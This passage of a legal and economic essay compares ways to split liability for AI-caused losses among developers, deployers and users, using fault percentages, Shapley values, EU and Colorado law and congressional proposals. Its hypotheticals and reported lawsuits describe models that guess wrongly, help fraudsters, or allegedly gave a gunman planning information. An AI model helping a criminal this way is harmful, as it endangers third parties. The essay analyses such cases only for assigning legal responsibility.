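The main objection is that a rich defendant with little fault may have to pay almost everything. If the developer were 1% at fault and the other two were bankrupt, it would owe the client $120,000. This looks unfair if the 1% measures what the developer did, but less so if, as Wright argued, the developer's negligence caused the whole loss and the 1% only means that others behaved much worse. Even on Wright's argument, such a large bill still seems somewhat unfair if a party's fault was slight in absolute terms.

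When the victim is also at fault, it is harder to justify making the other parties cover the whole shortfall. If the user itself had lost the $120,000 and the deployer were bankrupt, the deployer's $36,000 share could be split 50:20 between the developer and the user. The developer would then pay $85,714 in total, and the user would bear $34,286.

### Where the percentages come from

The imagined jury chose 50, 30 and 20 percent, but nothing in the facts shows that 45, 35 and 20 would have been wrong, which is the standard objection to dividing by fault. Unlike the Shapley value, which has axioms and a formula, a fault percentage has no stated method behind it.

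The *Restatement* lists two factors for juries to consider: the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. It gives no scale for either factor and no rule for combining them. If Sartorio is right, the strength of a causal connection can't be a degree of causation, so juries have to interpret it as something else, such as how likely the conduct was to lead to harm.

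One could try to divide responsibility using the economic test for negligence associated with the American judge Learned Hand. Under that test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A natural measure of fault is then the expected harm the precaution would have prevented, minus its cost.

Suppose that over a year, the three careless acts together create a 1% chance that a client loses $120,000. The expected loss is $1,200, and any one of the three precautions would prevent it. Per client, the developer's repair costs $300, the deployer's confirmation step costs $200 and looking up account numbers costs the user $20. But the deployer thinks the chance of a loss is only 0.25%, and the user thinks it is 0.02%. The savings can be calculated from the actual risk or from the risk that each party believed it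 was running:

| Party | Saving at the actual risk | Share of fault | Saving at the risk it believed | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $900 | 29.2% | $900 | 89.6% |
| Deployer | $1,000 | 32.5% | $100 | 10.0% |
| User | $1,180 | 38.3% | $4 | 0.4% |

Both calculations have a stated method, but their results differ on almost everything. Based on the actual risk, the user is most at fault, because it failed to take a very cheap precaution against a danger it couldn't see. Using each party's own beliefs leaves the user with almost no fault, but also rewards the deployer for not testing the model. Fault could instead be based on what each party should have believed, but someone would have to judge what that was.

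This suggests a reply to the objection. Dividing a loss by formula still takes judgement, because someone has to choose the baseline, the weights or whose beliefs to use. A jury can at least consider what the developer knew, whether it warned anyone and how easily the user could have been more careful, all of which the causal measures leave out.

The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the percentages predictable for a company deciding how much to spend on safety. The *Restatement*'s two steps help by limiting the jury's percentages to losses that the parties caused together.

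### The European directive

European law on defective products starts from joint and several liability and does not require proof of fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026. Products on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

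The directive doesn't cover the missing $120,000. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. To see how the directive divides responsibility, suppose instead that the manager tells the agent to turn off the heating in an empty house but forgets to give the address. The model guesses, nobody has to confirm the choice, and the pipes freeze in the client's holiday home, causing $120,000 of damage.

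The deployer is the manufacturer of the product, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a court finds that a defect in the model made the product defective, both companies are liable and the client can collect the full amount from either. The client has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the client shows that it is likely. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

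The developer has one defence that the deployer lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the instructions of the company that built the product. The developer would argue that the defect was the missing confirmation step. The deployer would answer that the confirmation step mattered only because the model guesses. The directive does not specify what happens when the product is defective for both reasons, as in the base case.

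The user's carelessness does not reduce either company's liability to the client, because the user is a third party. The client therefore recovers $120,000 even if the property firm is bankrupt. If the house had belonged to the careless user, a court could have reduced or refused the award. The directive also allows a reduction for the fault of people for whom the victim is responsible, so the companies might try to argue that the client is responsible for the manager it hired.

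Once one company has paid, it can seek repayment from the other under national law. The directive has no formula for their shares, so it leaves the division to 27 legal systems. One special rule protects small software makers. A manufacturer that built a defective software component into its product cannot recover anything from the component's maker if the maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive repayment.

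In AI supply chains, however, the deployer is often a small company building on a large developer's model. The special rule does not help that deployer. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

A deployer that builds on an open model can be in a worse position, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The deployer is still liable for defective components it chose to integrate, so it may have to pay for the whole loss without a claim under the directive against the model's developer.

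The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have accompanied these rules. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, warns that businesses and consumers now face different rules across the member states. In a report commissioned by Mozilla, the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the supply chain share liability when a claimant can show fault. Claimants would get better access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof, and in some cases companies would be liable regardless of fault.

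### Colorado's rule

Colorado has enacted a rule that divides liability by fault. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in one of these decisions, the court must allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation".

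Suppose the property firm uses software that unlawfully ranks disabled rental applicants lower. Under the Colorado act, the property firm is the deployer because it uses the software for its decisions. The software company that sells the tool is a developer. The company that trained the underlying model is also a developer if it designed or marketed the model for such tools, but not if somebody built the model into one without its knowledge. These labels differ from those in the base case, where the property firm is the user and the software company is the deployer.

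A developer is liable only if the firm used the software in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This gives developers a reason to state the intended uses narrowly in the contract, but how they advertise and configure the software also counts. The act also requires them to tell deployers about known risks and limitations.

The act does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that already exists under other law. So if a court awarded a rejected applicant $50,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to a property firm that couldn't pay, the applicant might recover only the remaining $20,000.

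The act also makes it harder for a developer to shift its share to the deployer by contract. A clause that makes one company cover liability for the other's acts in these cases is generally void. An exception applies if the developer gave the required information and the deployer used the software in a way the developer hadn't intended. Companies can still buy insurance.

This is a significant change because developers and deployers often divide liability by contract. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* points out that both are usually corporations that can negotiate who bears the risk, either before any harm occurs or when they settle a claim. Without a rule like Colorado's, a developer that a jury finds 50% at fault might pay nothing. However, the rule covers only discrimination, so a contract could still determine who pays in the base case.

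The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill for other states that combines parts of both approaches. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as a manufacturer, allow joint and several liability along the supply chain, and void contracts that shift the developer's liability onto other businesses. But it bases each party's share on its "actual contribution to the harm" instead of its relative fault. Read literally, this would make the three parties in the base case pay $40,000 each, because their acts contributed equally. The developer would pay $20,000 more if the damages were divided by fault.

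### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals have dealt mostly with whom a victim can sue and less with how the defendants should share the damages. Several would make it easier to sue the developer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the *AI LEAD Act* would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn. The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who operates an AI system for their own use or for a third party's, so the term covers both the deployer and the user in the base case.

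In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety requirements for frontier models, but according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

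The client in the base case looks like such a third party, since it never used the agent and nobody intended the payment. If the draft became law and a court read it this way, the client could sue the developer without first working out what the deployer and the user did wrong. The developer would still want repayment from the other two, and a rule about whom the client can sue does not settle how much they should repay.

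States could continue to answer that question. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors presented the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

Other proposals would spread liability more widely or narrow it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would impose on both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

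The effect of protecting one party depends on the rule for dividing liability among the others. Suppose a law shields the developer in the base case, the user is bankrupt and liability is proportionate. If the jury still counts the developer's 50% of the fault, the client recovers only the deployer's $36,000. If the jury compares only the deployer and the user, their shares become 60% and 40%, and the client recovers $72,000. Under joint and several liability, the deployer owes the whole $120,000, including the part that reflects the developer's fault.

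### The party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply

One could also set aside blame and put liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents and precautions are both costly, and society loses least overall when the party with the cheapest effective precaution takes it. Making that party liable gives it a reason to do so. A court also doesn't need to compare a careless instruction with a careless product launch.

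With the earlier figures, the user is the cheapest avoider, since account numbers cost it $20 and the other precautions cost $200 or more. But the developer's cost per client falls as the number of clients grows. If its $300 per client comes from spreading a $3 million repair over 10,000 clients, the same repair would cost $3 per client if there were a million. The developer becomes the cheapest avoider once the model serves more than 150,000 clients. This is a strong argument for holding the developers of widely used models liable, and it applies even when a developer's conduct was no worse than anyone else's.

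The developer's knowledge is also a reason to hold it liable. A user that believes the risk is tiny will not take even a cheap precaution if it seems to cost more than it saves. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party was best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. In the base case, that party is the developer, because it knew how often the model guesses.

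Scholars of AI liability have adopted parts of this reasoning. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, argue that liability along the AI supply chain should give each party an incentive to reduce the total cost of accidents efficiently. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law about component suppliers and lists several factors for courts to consider, including the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, expertise, foreseeability and how far each party took part in the harmful outcome. Because courts would weigh all of these factors, the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply would not automatically pay for everything.

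Choosing the wrong party may not matter much if the companies can bargain. If there are only 10,000 clients and the developer is liable, it can offer users a $30 discount for supplying account numbers, which leaves each user $10 better off and saves the developer $270 compared with repairing the model. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally that parties who can bargain cheaply will tend to reach the efficient arrangement whichever of them the law initially makes liable.

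Bargaining works less well when users are numerous or uninformed, and the client is not part of the bargain. Liability also gives a party little reason to take care if it could never pay the damages. Someone with $5,000 can lose at most $5,000 in a lawsuit, however large the harm. These are further reasons to put liability on a solvent company upstream, even when the user could prevent the harm more cheaply.

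The approach has two weaknesses. It can place the whole loss on a party that did nothing wrong, just because that party could have prevented it cheaply, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea that people should pay for their own misconduct. It also works badly when several precautions are worth taking, because it looks for a single avoider. Suppose the developer's repair costs $3 per client, and the repair and the account numbers each independently prevent nine in ten wrong payments. The repair reduces the expected loss from $1,200 to $120 a year, and spending another $20 on account numbers reduces it to $12. If only the developer is liable, the user has no legal reason to spend the $20.

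## When no single party was needed for the harm

In the base case, the client would have kept the money if any one party had been careful. Other AI harms have more causes than they need, so one party's care would not have prevented them. For example, a criminal can put the same request to several models, or a safeguard can fail in two places at once.

Ferey and Dehez sort these overdetermined cases by whether each act was necessary for the harm and whether it was sufficient. Each of the two campfires was sufficient but not necessary, each push on Paul's car was neither, and the 50-unit firm at the salmon pond was necessary but not sufficient.

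AI companies are in similar positions in three hypothetical frauds. In each, a fraudster poses as a roofing company, and a property firm sends $120,000 of its client's money to the fraudster's account.

- Parallel models: the fraudster has the models of two labs (that is, two developers) write to the manager at the same time. Both models should have refused, and either one's messages would have convinced her.
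- Failed flag: the fraudster's email reaches the property firm's payment agent. To stop the payment, the developer's model had to flag the email and the deployer had to pass the flag to a person. The model missed the email, and the deployer had switched off its alerts anyway.
- Standby rival: the fraudster uses only lab A's model. If it had refused, he would have turned to lab B's, which would have done the job just as well.

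| Case and party | But-for charge | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel models: fraudster | $120,000 | $80,000 | 1 |
| Parallel models: each lab | $0 | $20,000 | 1/2 |
| Failed flag: developer | $0 | $60,000 | 1/2 |
| Failed flag: deployer | $0 | $60,000 | 1/2 |
| Standby rival: fraudster | $120,000 | $60,000 or $120,000 | 1 |
| Standby rival: lab A | $0 | $60,000 or $0 | 1/2 or 1 |
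| Standby rival: lab B | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The failed-flag rows divide the loss between the two companies only, on the assumption that the fraudster has vanished.

### Two labs and one fraudster

The parallel-models case has the same harm function as the salmon pond. No harm occurs without the fraudster, and he needs at least one lab. If the three parties join in a random order, the fraudster adds the whole loss unless he comes first, so he adds it in four of the six orders. Lab A adds it only if the fraudster comes first and lab A second, which is one order in six. The fraudster's share is therefore 2/3 and each lab's is 1/6, as Ferey and Dehez find for the pond.

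The but-for test assigns all the responsibility to the fraudster and none to the labs, because the harm would have happened without either lab as long as the other was involved. Ferey and Dehez think this division "could hardly be considered fair" in the pond case. It looks fairer here only because the necessary party is a criminal. The test would give the same result if he had made an honest mistake and both labs had been reckless.

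They trace the problem to the test's single comparison. Lab A adds nothing to a group that already contains the fraudster and lab B, because those two are enough to cause the loss. But if the group contains only the fraudster, lab A adds the whole $120,000 loss. A party can therefore contribute to a harm that would have happened without it.

Legal rules often consider what one cause would have done alone, even when it actually combined with others, so the fact that the fraudster never acted with lab A alone is not in itself a reason to ignore that case. The *Restatement* treats each of the two campfires as a factual cause of the fire. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of model rules, count each activity as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time.

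### What happens as suppliers multiply

Now suppose the fraudster runs n labs' models at once and any one is enough. There are n + 1 parties. A lab adds the loss only if the fraudster comes first, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1), and that lab comes next, which then has a probability of 1/n. So:

- each lab's Shapley share = 1/(n(n + 1))
- all the labs' shares together = 1/(n + 1)
- the fraudster's share = n/(n + 1)

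The same fractions appear in economics. *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game* (Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt, 2005) gives a general formula for dividing the gains from trade in a market of buyers and sellers. With one seller, one item and b buyers, the seller gets b/(b + 1) of the gains and each buyer gets 1/(b(b + 1)).

If the loss is divided by degree of responsibility, by contrast, the labs together bear half of it, however many labs there are. One lab's refusal would matter only if the other n − 1 also refused, so each lab scores 1/n and the labs' scores total 1. The fraudster also scores 1, so each side's share is half once the scores are rescaled to total 1.

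| Number of labs | Each lab, Shapley | Labs together, Shapley | Each lab, rescaled degree | Labs together, rescaled degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 15 | $500 | $7,500 | $4,000 | $60,000 |

The falling share makes sense in a market, where a seller with fifteen buyers can hold out for a high price. Liggett and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to its alternatives partly because it makes the price change gradually as buyers arrive. The falling share also makes sense for someone deciding where to intervene, since arresting the fraudster would prevent the loss and persuading one of the fifteen labs to refuse would not.

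As a way to divide damages, it looks perverse to me only on the labs' side of the ledger.

Few people would mind the fraudster paying more. But fifteen labs have now failed in the same duty as the one lab did before, and together they pay only one-eighth of what it paid.

This may also hurt the client. If the fraudster has vanished and liability is proportionate, the client recovers $40,000 when two labs were careless but only $7,500 when fifteen were. Under joint and several liability, the labs must cover the fraudster's share. Because their positions are identical, each pays an equal part of the $120,000 whichever formula the court uses. Fraudsters rarely pay, so the choice of liability rule will often matter more than the choice of formula.

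The labs' combined share stays at a half, which avoids the falling total, but nothing about their conduct explains why it should be a half. The share depends on how many other parties were necessary. If the fraud had also needed a careless bank, the bank would score 1 and the labs' combined share would drop to a third.

Braham and van Hees's method of counting sufficient groups produces the same split, depending on which groups are counted. Under their preferred count, fifteen labs together owe about $55, but if only minimal groups are counted, the labs owe exactly half the total.

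Neither formula reliably puts most of the loss on the fraudster. Ferey and Dehez quote an asbestos example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 21 defendants each expose a worker to 5 units and 100 units are enough to cause cancer. Suppose the fraudster needs 100 forged references and gets five from each of 21 labs' models. No single lab was necessary, since 20 would have been enough. The fraudster's joining produces the loss only if at least 20 labs have joined before him, so his Shapley share is 2/22, or $10,909. Each lab's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and rescaling leaves the fraudster with $10,435. His share is now below a tenth because there were fewer labs to spare, even though he meant to steal the money in both versions.

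### Blaming the suppliers as a group

In the parallel-models case, neither lab could have saved the client by refusing alone, but they could have done so by both refusing. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) handles such cases by assigning blame to the group first. In its example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects ten others to overfish, so he does too. Under a measure based on the difference he expected to make, he gets almost no blame.

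For a group, they compare what happened with what the members could have brought about by coordinating:

group blame = (reduction in the probability of the harm) × (M − extra cost of coordinating)/M

The number M sets how much weight the cost gets. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on limits, the group's blame is close to 1 and each fisherman's is about 1/100. If no two of them spoke the same language, everyone's blame is close to zero.

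Suppose a shared policy on impersonation would have cut the probability of the fraud from 1 to 0.1, at a cost of a third of M. The two labs' group blame is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, or 0.3 each, whereas the but-for test would assign neither lab any blame. But reducing blame to allow for cost suits fishermen better than labs. Each lab should have refused to help regardless of what the other did, so the difficulty of reaching an agreement is a weak excuse.

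### A flag that two companies had to handle

In the failed-flag case, as with the two campfires, either company's failure was enough to let the payment through. Whichever company joins first adds the whole loss, so each pays $60,000. Each also has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the other's failure would have to change before its own became decisive. Both escape under the but-for test, because the developer can say that nobody would have seen a flag, and the deployer can say that there was no flag to pass on.

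If the fraudster is also a party, the harm function is the same as for parallel models, and the shares are again $80,000, $20,000 and $20,000. The formulas give the same result whether two labs each gave too much help or two companies each did too little to stop a crime.

The but-for result is especially odd compared with the base case, because it gives the companies a better defence when their safety system is more fragile. In the base case, each precaution would have worked by itself, so all three parties were but-for causes. Here the precautions work only together, so when both fail, neither company is a but-for cause.

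*Responsibility for outcomes one could not have prevented alone* is a wider problem.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines definitions under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, they had a strategy to prevent it. In its example, a nuclear launch needs the President's authorisation and two officers' keys. A responsibility gap occurs when the President authorises the launch and at least one officer declines to turn their key. The developer and the deployer are in a similar position, since neither could have guaranteed that the fraud would be stopped.

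Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a closely similar case. A chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Each knows what to do but keeps reading a magazine instead. Sartorio argues that both are responsible for the explosion, since otherwise each worker's wrong would excuse the other's, even though the plant exploded because both behaved badly.

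Sartorio then replaces one of the workers with a machine that is supposed to press the second button, but the button jams. The remaining worker still behaved badly, but was lucky, because pressing the first button would have achieved nothing, and the reason was not someone else's wrongdoing. Sartorio thinks the worker is responsible for not trying, but not for the explosion.

She holds that the failure to press the button did not cause the explosion in either version. If it did, she argues, then someone who fails to swim out to a drowning child would be a cause of the death even if sharks would have made the rescue impossible. She concludes that people can be responsible for outcomes they did not cause, which conflicts with Porter and colleagues' view that blame requires causation. Supporters of the NESS test can keep that requirement by calling each worker's failure a cause, but then they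 have to explain why the shark case is different.

The formal measures also give different results for the jammed button. Suppose an unpreventable server outage had blocked the deployer's alerts. The client would have lost the money even if both companies had been careful, so the developer's carelessness adds no harm and its Shapley share is zero. If the causal model has a variable for the outage, however, the developer still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because changing that one variable, so that the server worked, would have made its flag decisive. The Shapley value fits Sartorio's judgement better here.

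Her distinction would be hard to apply to a language model. If a properly tested model still missed the email, as any detector sometimes will, the miss would resemble the jammed button. The deployer that had switched off its alerts would then owe nothing, but it would owe $60,000 for the same conduct if the developer had skipped the tests.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the first safeguard worked, because it raised a flag, and the decision not to alert the police was a but-for cause of the harm if the police would have prevented the attack. If the police would have done nothing, the harm was again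 overdetermined.

### A rival that stood ready

In the standby-rival case, lab A's share depends on what we assume the fraudster would have done without it. If he would have had no help, he could have done no harm, so he and lab A each pay $60,000. If he would have turned to lab B, he could have caused the whole loss without lab A, so lab A added nothing and pays nothing. Ferey and Dehez's baseline of careful conduct does not determine which assumption to use, because lab B is not one of the parties and never helped with this fraud.

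Making lab B a party produces a stranger result. The fraudster could have caused the loss with either lab's model, so the harm function is the same as for parallel models. Lab B would owe $20,000 even though its model wrote nothing for the fraud, because the harm function depends on what each group could have done, not on which model the fraudster used.

Chockler and Halpern suspect that legal practice would hold Billy partly responsible for breaking the bottle even when Suzy's rock hits it first. Partial responsibility seems doubtful for lab B, which didn't even do the equivalent of throwing a rock. In Sartorio's more persuasive comparison, she and a sniper both shoot at her enemy, but only the sniper's bullet reaches him. She is responsible for trying to kill him, but not for his death.

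A court should therefore establish which lab's model the fraudster used before it calculates shares. A detailed causal model can represent this with variables for which lab's model wrote the messages. Lab B is then not a cause and scores 0. Lab A scores 1 or 1/2, depending, as with Suzy's throw, on whether one may hold fixed that lab B's model wrote nothing.

Often nobody can be sure what the rival's model would have done. If there was a 70% chance that it would have helped, the expected loss without lab A is $84,000, so lab A's but-for charge is $36,000. Its Shapley share is half of that, $18,000.

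### "Someone else would have supplied it"

In the standby-rival case, Lab A defends itself by arguing that refusing would have been pointless. Labs and their critics will probably argue about this defence often, since several companies usually sell models with similar abilities.

With parallel models, each lab can use the defence by pointing to the other's carelessness. If a court accepts it from both, neither pays, even though the client would have kept the money if both had taken proper care. The same is true of the failed flag, where each company says the other would have let the fraud through anyway.

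In the case of the standby rival, only lab A needs the defence. The defence still relies on a wrong, here one that lab B never had to commit, although it may seem stronger because lab B really was available. Accepting it would mean that neither lab was responsible, since lab A would be excused because lab B would have been careless, and lab B wasn't involved.

The defence is much stronger if the substitute did not depend on anyone else's carelessness. Suppose the fraudster could have copied an equally convincing letter from a book of business templates. The client would then have lost the money even if every lab had been careful, as in the case of the jammed button. A reasonable test is therefore whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had met their duties. If so, a supplier can fairly say that its carelessness made no difference; otherwise, its defence relies on others having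 been careless too.

Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* on a suit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the alleged gunman information about timing, location and weapons. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources on the internet.

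The public availability of a fact does not show that this person would have found it, or combined it with the other facts, without help. The suit also claims that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. Public web pages could have replaced ChatGPT's answers, but they do not affect whether a careful company would have noticed the conversation and raised the alarm. The relevant question for that claim is what would have happened after an alert.

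## Who counts as a party, and whether the AI system gets a share

Dividing responsibility for a harm requires a list of the parties, and it is not always obvious who belongs on it. The developer in the base case might be two companies, a lab that trained the model and a subsidiary that fine-tuned it for payments. The agent could also count as a party, since it picked the wrong roofers. Under some rules, counting the developer as two parties or including the agent changes everyone's share, even though nobody behaved differently.

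### One developer or two

Suppose the lab's model guesses when an account number is missing, the subsidiary failed to correct this, and the client would have kept the money if either company had been careful. The loss then has four necessary causes instead of three, and each party's Shapley share is $30,000. The lab and the subsidiary together owe $60,000, whereas a single developer would owe $40,000. The deployer and the user each owe $10,000 less.

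Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same effect in markets for training data, where a larger share means more pay. If two providers are both necessary, each gets half the value. If one of them registers as two providers whose data are both necessary, it gets two-thirds. In general, when one of n necessary parties turns into k necessary parties, its total Shapley share grows by a factor of:

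nk / (n + k − 1)

In the base case, n is 3 and k is 2, so the factor is 1.5. If the developer were made up of ten necessary companies, it would owe $100,000, and the deployer and the user would owe $10,000 each.

Splitting into separate parties benefits a data seller but hurts a company that owes damages, so the developer would ask a court to treat the lab and the subsidiary as one party. The other two parties would ask the court to treat the lab and the subsidiary separately.

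The effect reverses when the parts can replace each other. If a $120,000 loss required carelessness by both a lab and a user, each owes $60,000. If the lab had instead worked through two sister companies that both supplied the faulty model for the task, and either one's supply was enough when combined with the user's carelessness, the harm function would be the same as in the parallel-models case. The user would owe $80,000 and each supplier $20,000, so the lab's side would pay $40,000 instead of $60,000.

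In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) use this game to show that other rules can be even easier to exploit. Before the split, any rule that treats equals equally charges the lab and the user half each. After the split, the only division in the core charges the user everything, because neither supplier adds harm to a group that already contains the other. Under a rule that always picks a core division, the lab could therefore reduce its bill from $60,000 to nothing by duplicating itself.

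Degrees of responsibility respond differently to the two splits:

| Parties | Shapley share of the developer's side | Degree of responsibility of each of its companies | Its side's share after rescaling the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, one developer | $40,000 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Base case, lab and subsidiary | $60,000 | 1 | $60,000 |
| One lab and one user | $60,000 | 1 | $60,000 |
| Two interchangeable suppliers and one user | $40,000 | 1/2 | $60,000 |

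After the first split, everyone's raw score is still 1, so the deployer and the user don't look less responsible just because the developer has a subsidiary. But the second split lets a lab halve its raw score by duplicating itself. Rescaling the scores stops duplication from helping the lab's side, but a necessary subsidiary then costs that side $20,000, as it does under the Shapley value.

### Why no formula avoids both problems

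Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule whose shares add up to the whole harm and depend only on the harm function is immune to both merging and splitting. One example is enough to prove this. Suppose some rule is immune, and that A alone or B alone would have caused $20,000 of harm and C alone $40,000. A and B together would have caused $80,000, and either of them together with C would have caused $60,000. All three together caused $120,000.

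1. Merge A and B. The merged party alone causes $80,000 and C alone causes $40,000. Those figures could equally have come from three identical parties, two of which merged. Identical parties pay the same, so each of the three would pay $40,000 and the merged pair $80,000. Since A and B are also identical to each other, A, B and C must each pay $40,000 in the original case.
2. Merge B and C instead. The merged party alone causes $60,000 and A alone causes $20,000. Those figures could have come from four identical parties, three of which merged. Each of the four would pay $30,000, so B and C together must pay $90,000.

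B and C owed $80,000 as separate parties and owe $90,000 as one, so the rule is not immune after all.

A court can avoid this result by using information that is not in the harm function. A jury that gave the developer 50% of the fault could split that into 30% for the lab and 20% for the subsidiary, leaving the deployer's and user's shares unchanged. Dividing by fault allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

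The Shapley value does offer some protection against manipulation once the list of parties is fixed. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, prove that a group cannot lower its total by changing which of its members are said to have caused what, as long as the harm that outsiders add stays the same. If the lab and the subsidiary had also caused a separate $10,000 loss by themselves, together they would owe $10,000 for it whether the loss was attributed to the lab alone or to both.

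Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, also fix the list of parties, but let some of them form a partnership in which no member contributes anything unless all of them do. They find that equal division is the only rule that treats equals equally and never changes the members' total when they form or dissolve a partnership. It does this by ignoring who caused what, so a cloud company whose servers worked perfectly would owe as much as the developer. Keeping the members' total unchanged does not justify that result.

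### Dividing first among groups

The usual solution is to divide the harm among groups before dividing it among their members. Guillermo Owen proposed this in 1977, and *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes his method as applying the Shapley value twice. The first round treats each group as a single party. The second round divides each group's share among its members, using a new harm function that gives the amount each subgroup would have owed in the first round if the group's other members had been careful.

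In the base case, the lab and the subsidiary form one group, and the deployer and the user each form their own. Each group owes $40,000, and the lab and the subsidiary split their group's share equally, at $20,000 each. The two interchangeable suppliers owe $60,000 as a group, or $30,000 each. Neither split now changes what parties outside the group pay.

The roofing chain illustrates the second round. Suppose the lab's fault alone was enough to lose the first instalment, but the later two would have been safe if the subsidiary had been careful. The developer's group owes $65,000, as a single developer did. With a careful subsidiary, the lab would have owed $30,000, and with a careful lab, the subsidiary would have owed nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $47,500 for the lab and $17,500 for the subsidiary. Under the ordinary Shapley value, they would have owed $55,000 and $25,000,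 which is $15,000 more in total.

The Owen value and Burnat and Davidson's repair for data markets both depend on someone knowing which parties belong together. Burnat and Davidson group data that appear to be copies or close variants, then compute shares for the groups. In their tests on artificial data, providers who submitted copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. But if a provider divides a dataset cleanly in two, nothing in the data links the halves, so the market needs evidence about ownership, such as identity checks or linked accounts.

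Courts are better placed than data markets to tell which companies belong to one group, because they can order companies to disclose who owns them. It would be harder to decide if a lab owned 30% of a deployer, or if a deployer had agreed to use only one lab's models. No formula can determine whether such companies are one group.

The method also treats all groups alike, whatever their size. If one company had both built the model and sold the agent, it and the user would each owe $60,000 in the base case. If two separate companies had made the same two mistakes, they would owe $80,000 between them, and the user would owe $40,000 for the same careless instruction.

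Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who noticed that people bargaining over a gain can do worse by combining into one party than by bargaining separately. Combining is an advantage when they are dividing a bill instead.

One response is to weight each group by its number of members. This removes the paradox in the base case, but it also undoes the repair, because the lab and the subsidiary have twice the weight of the deployer or the user and owe $60,000 again. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defends a version of these weights for bargaining, arguing that people who join a group should keep their own chance to make proposals. Under that version, even a member who contributes nothing can increase the group's share. This may be reasonable in a negotiation, but it makes little sense for damages.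 If the developer had a sister company that did nothing wrong, the developer's group would owe $60,000 instead of $40,000.

Vidal-Puga thinks the Owen value suits groups that are fixed from outside, such as the member states of a federation. Corporate groups fit that description when they exist for reasons unrelated to liability, but they fit it less well when a company sets up subsidiaries to limit what it might owe.

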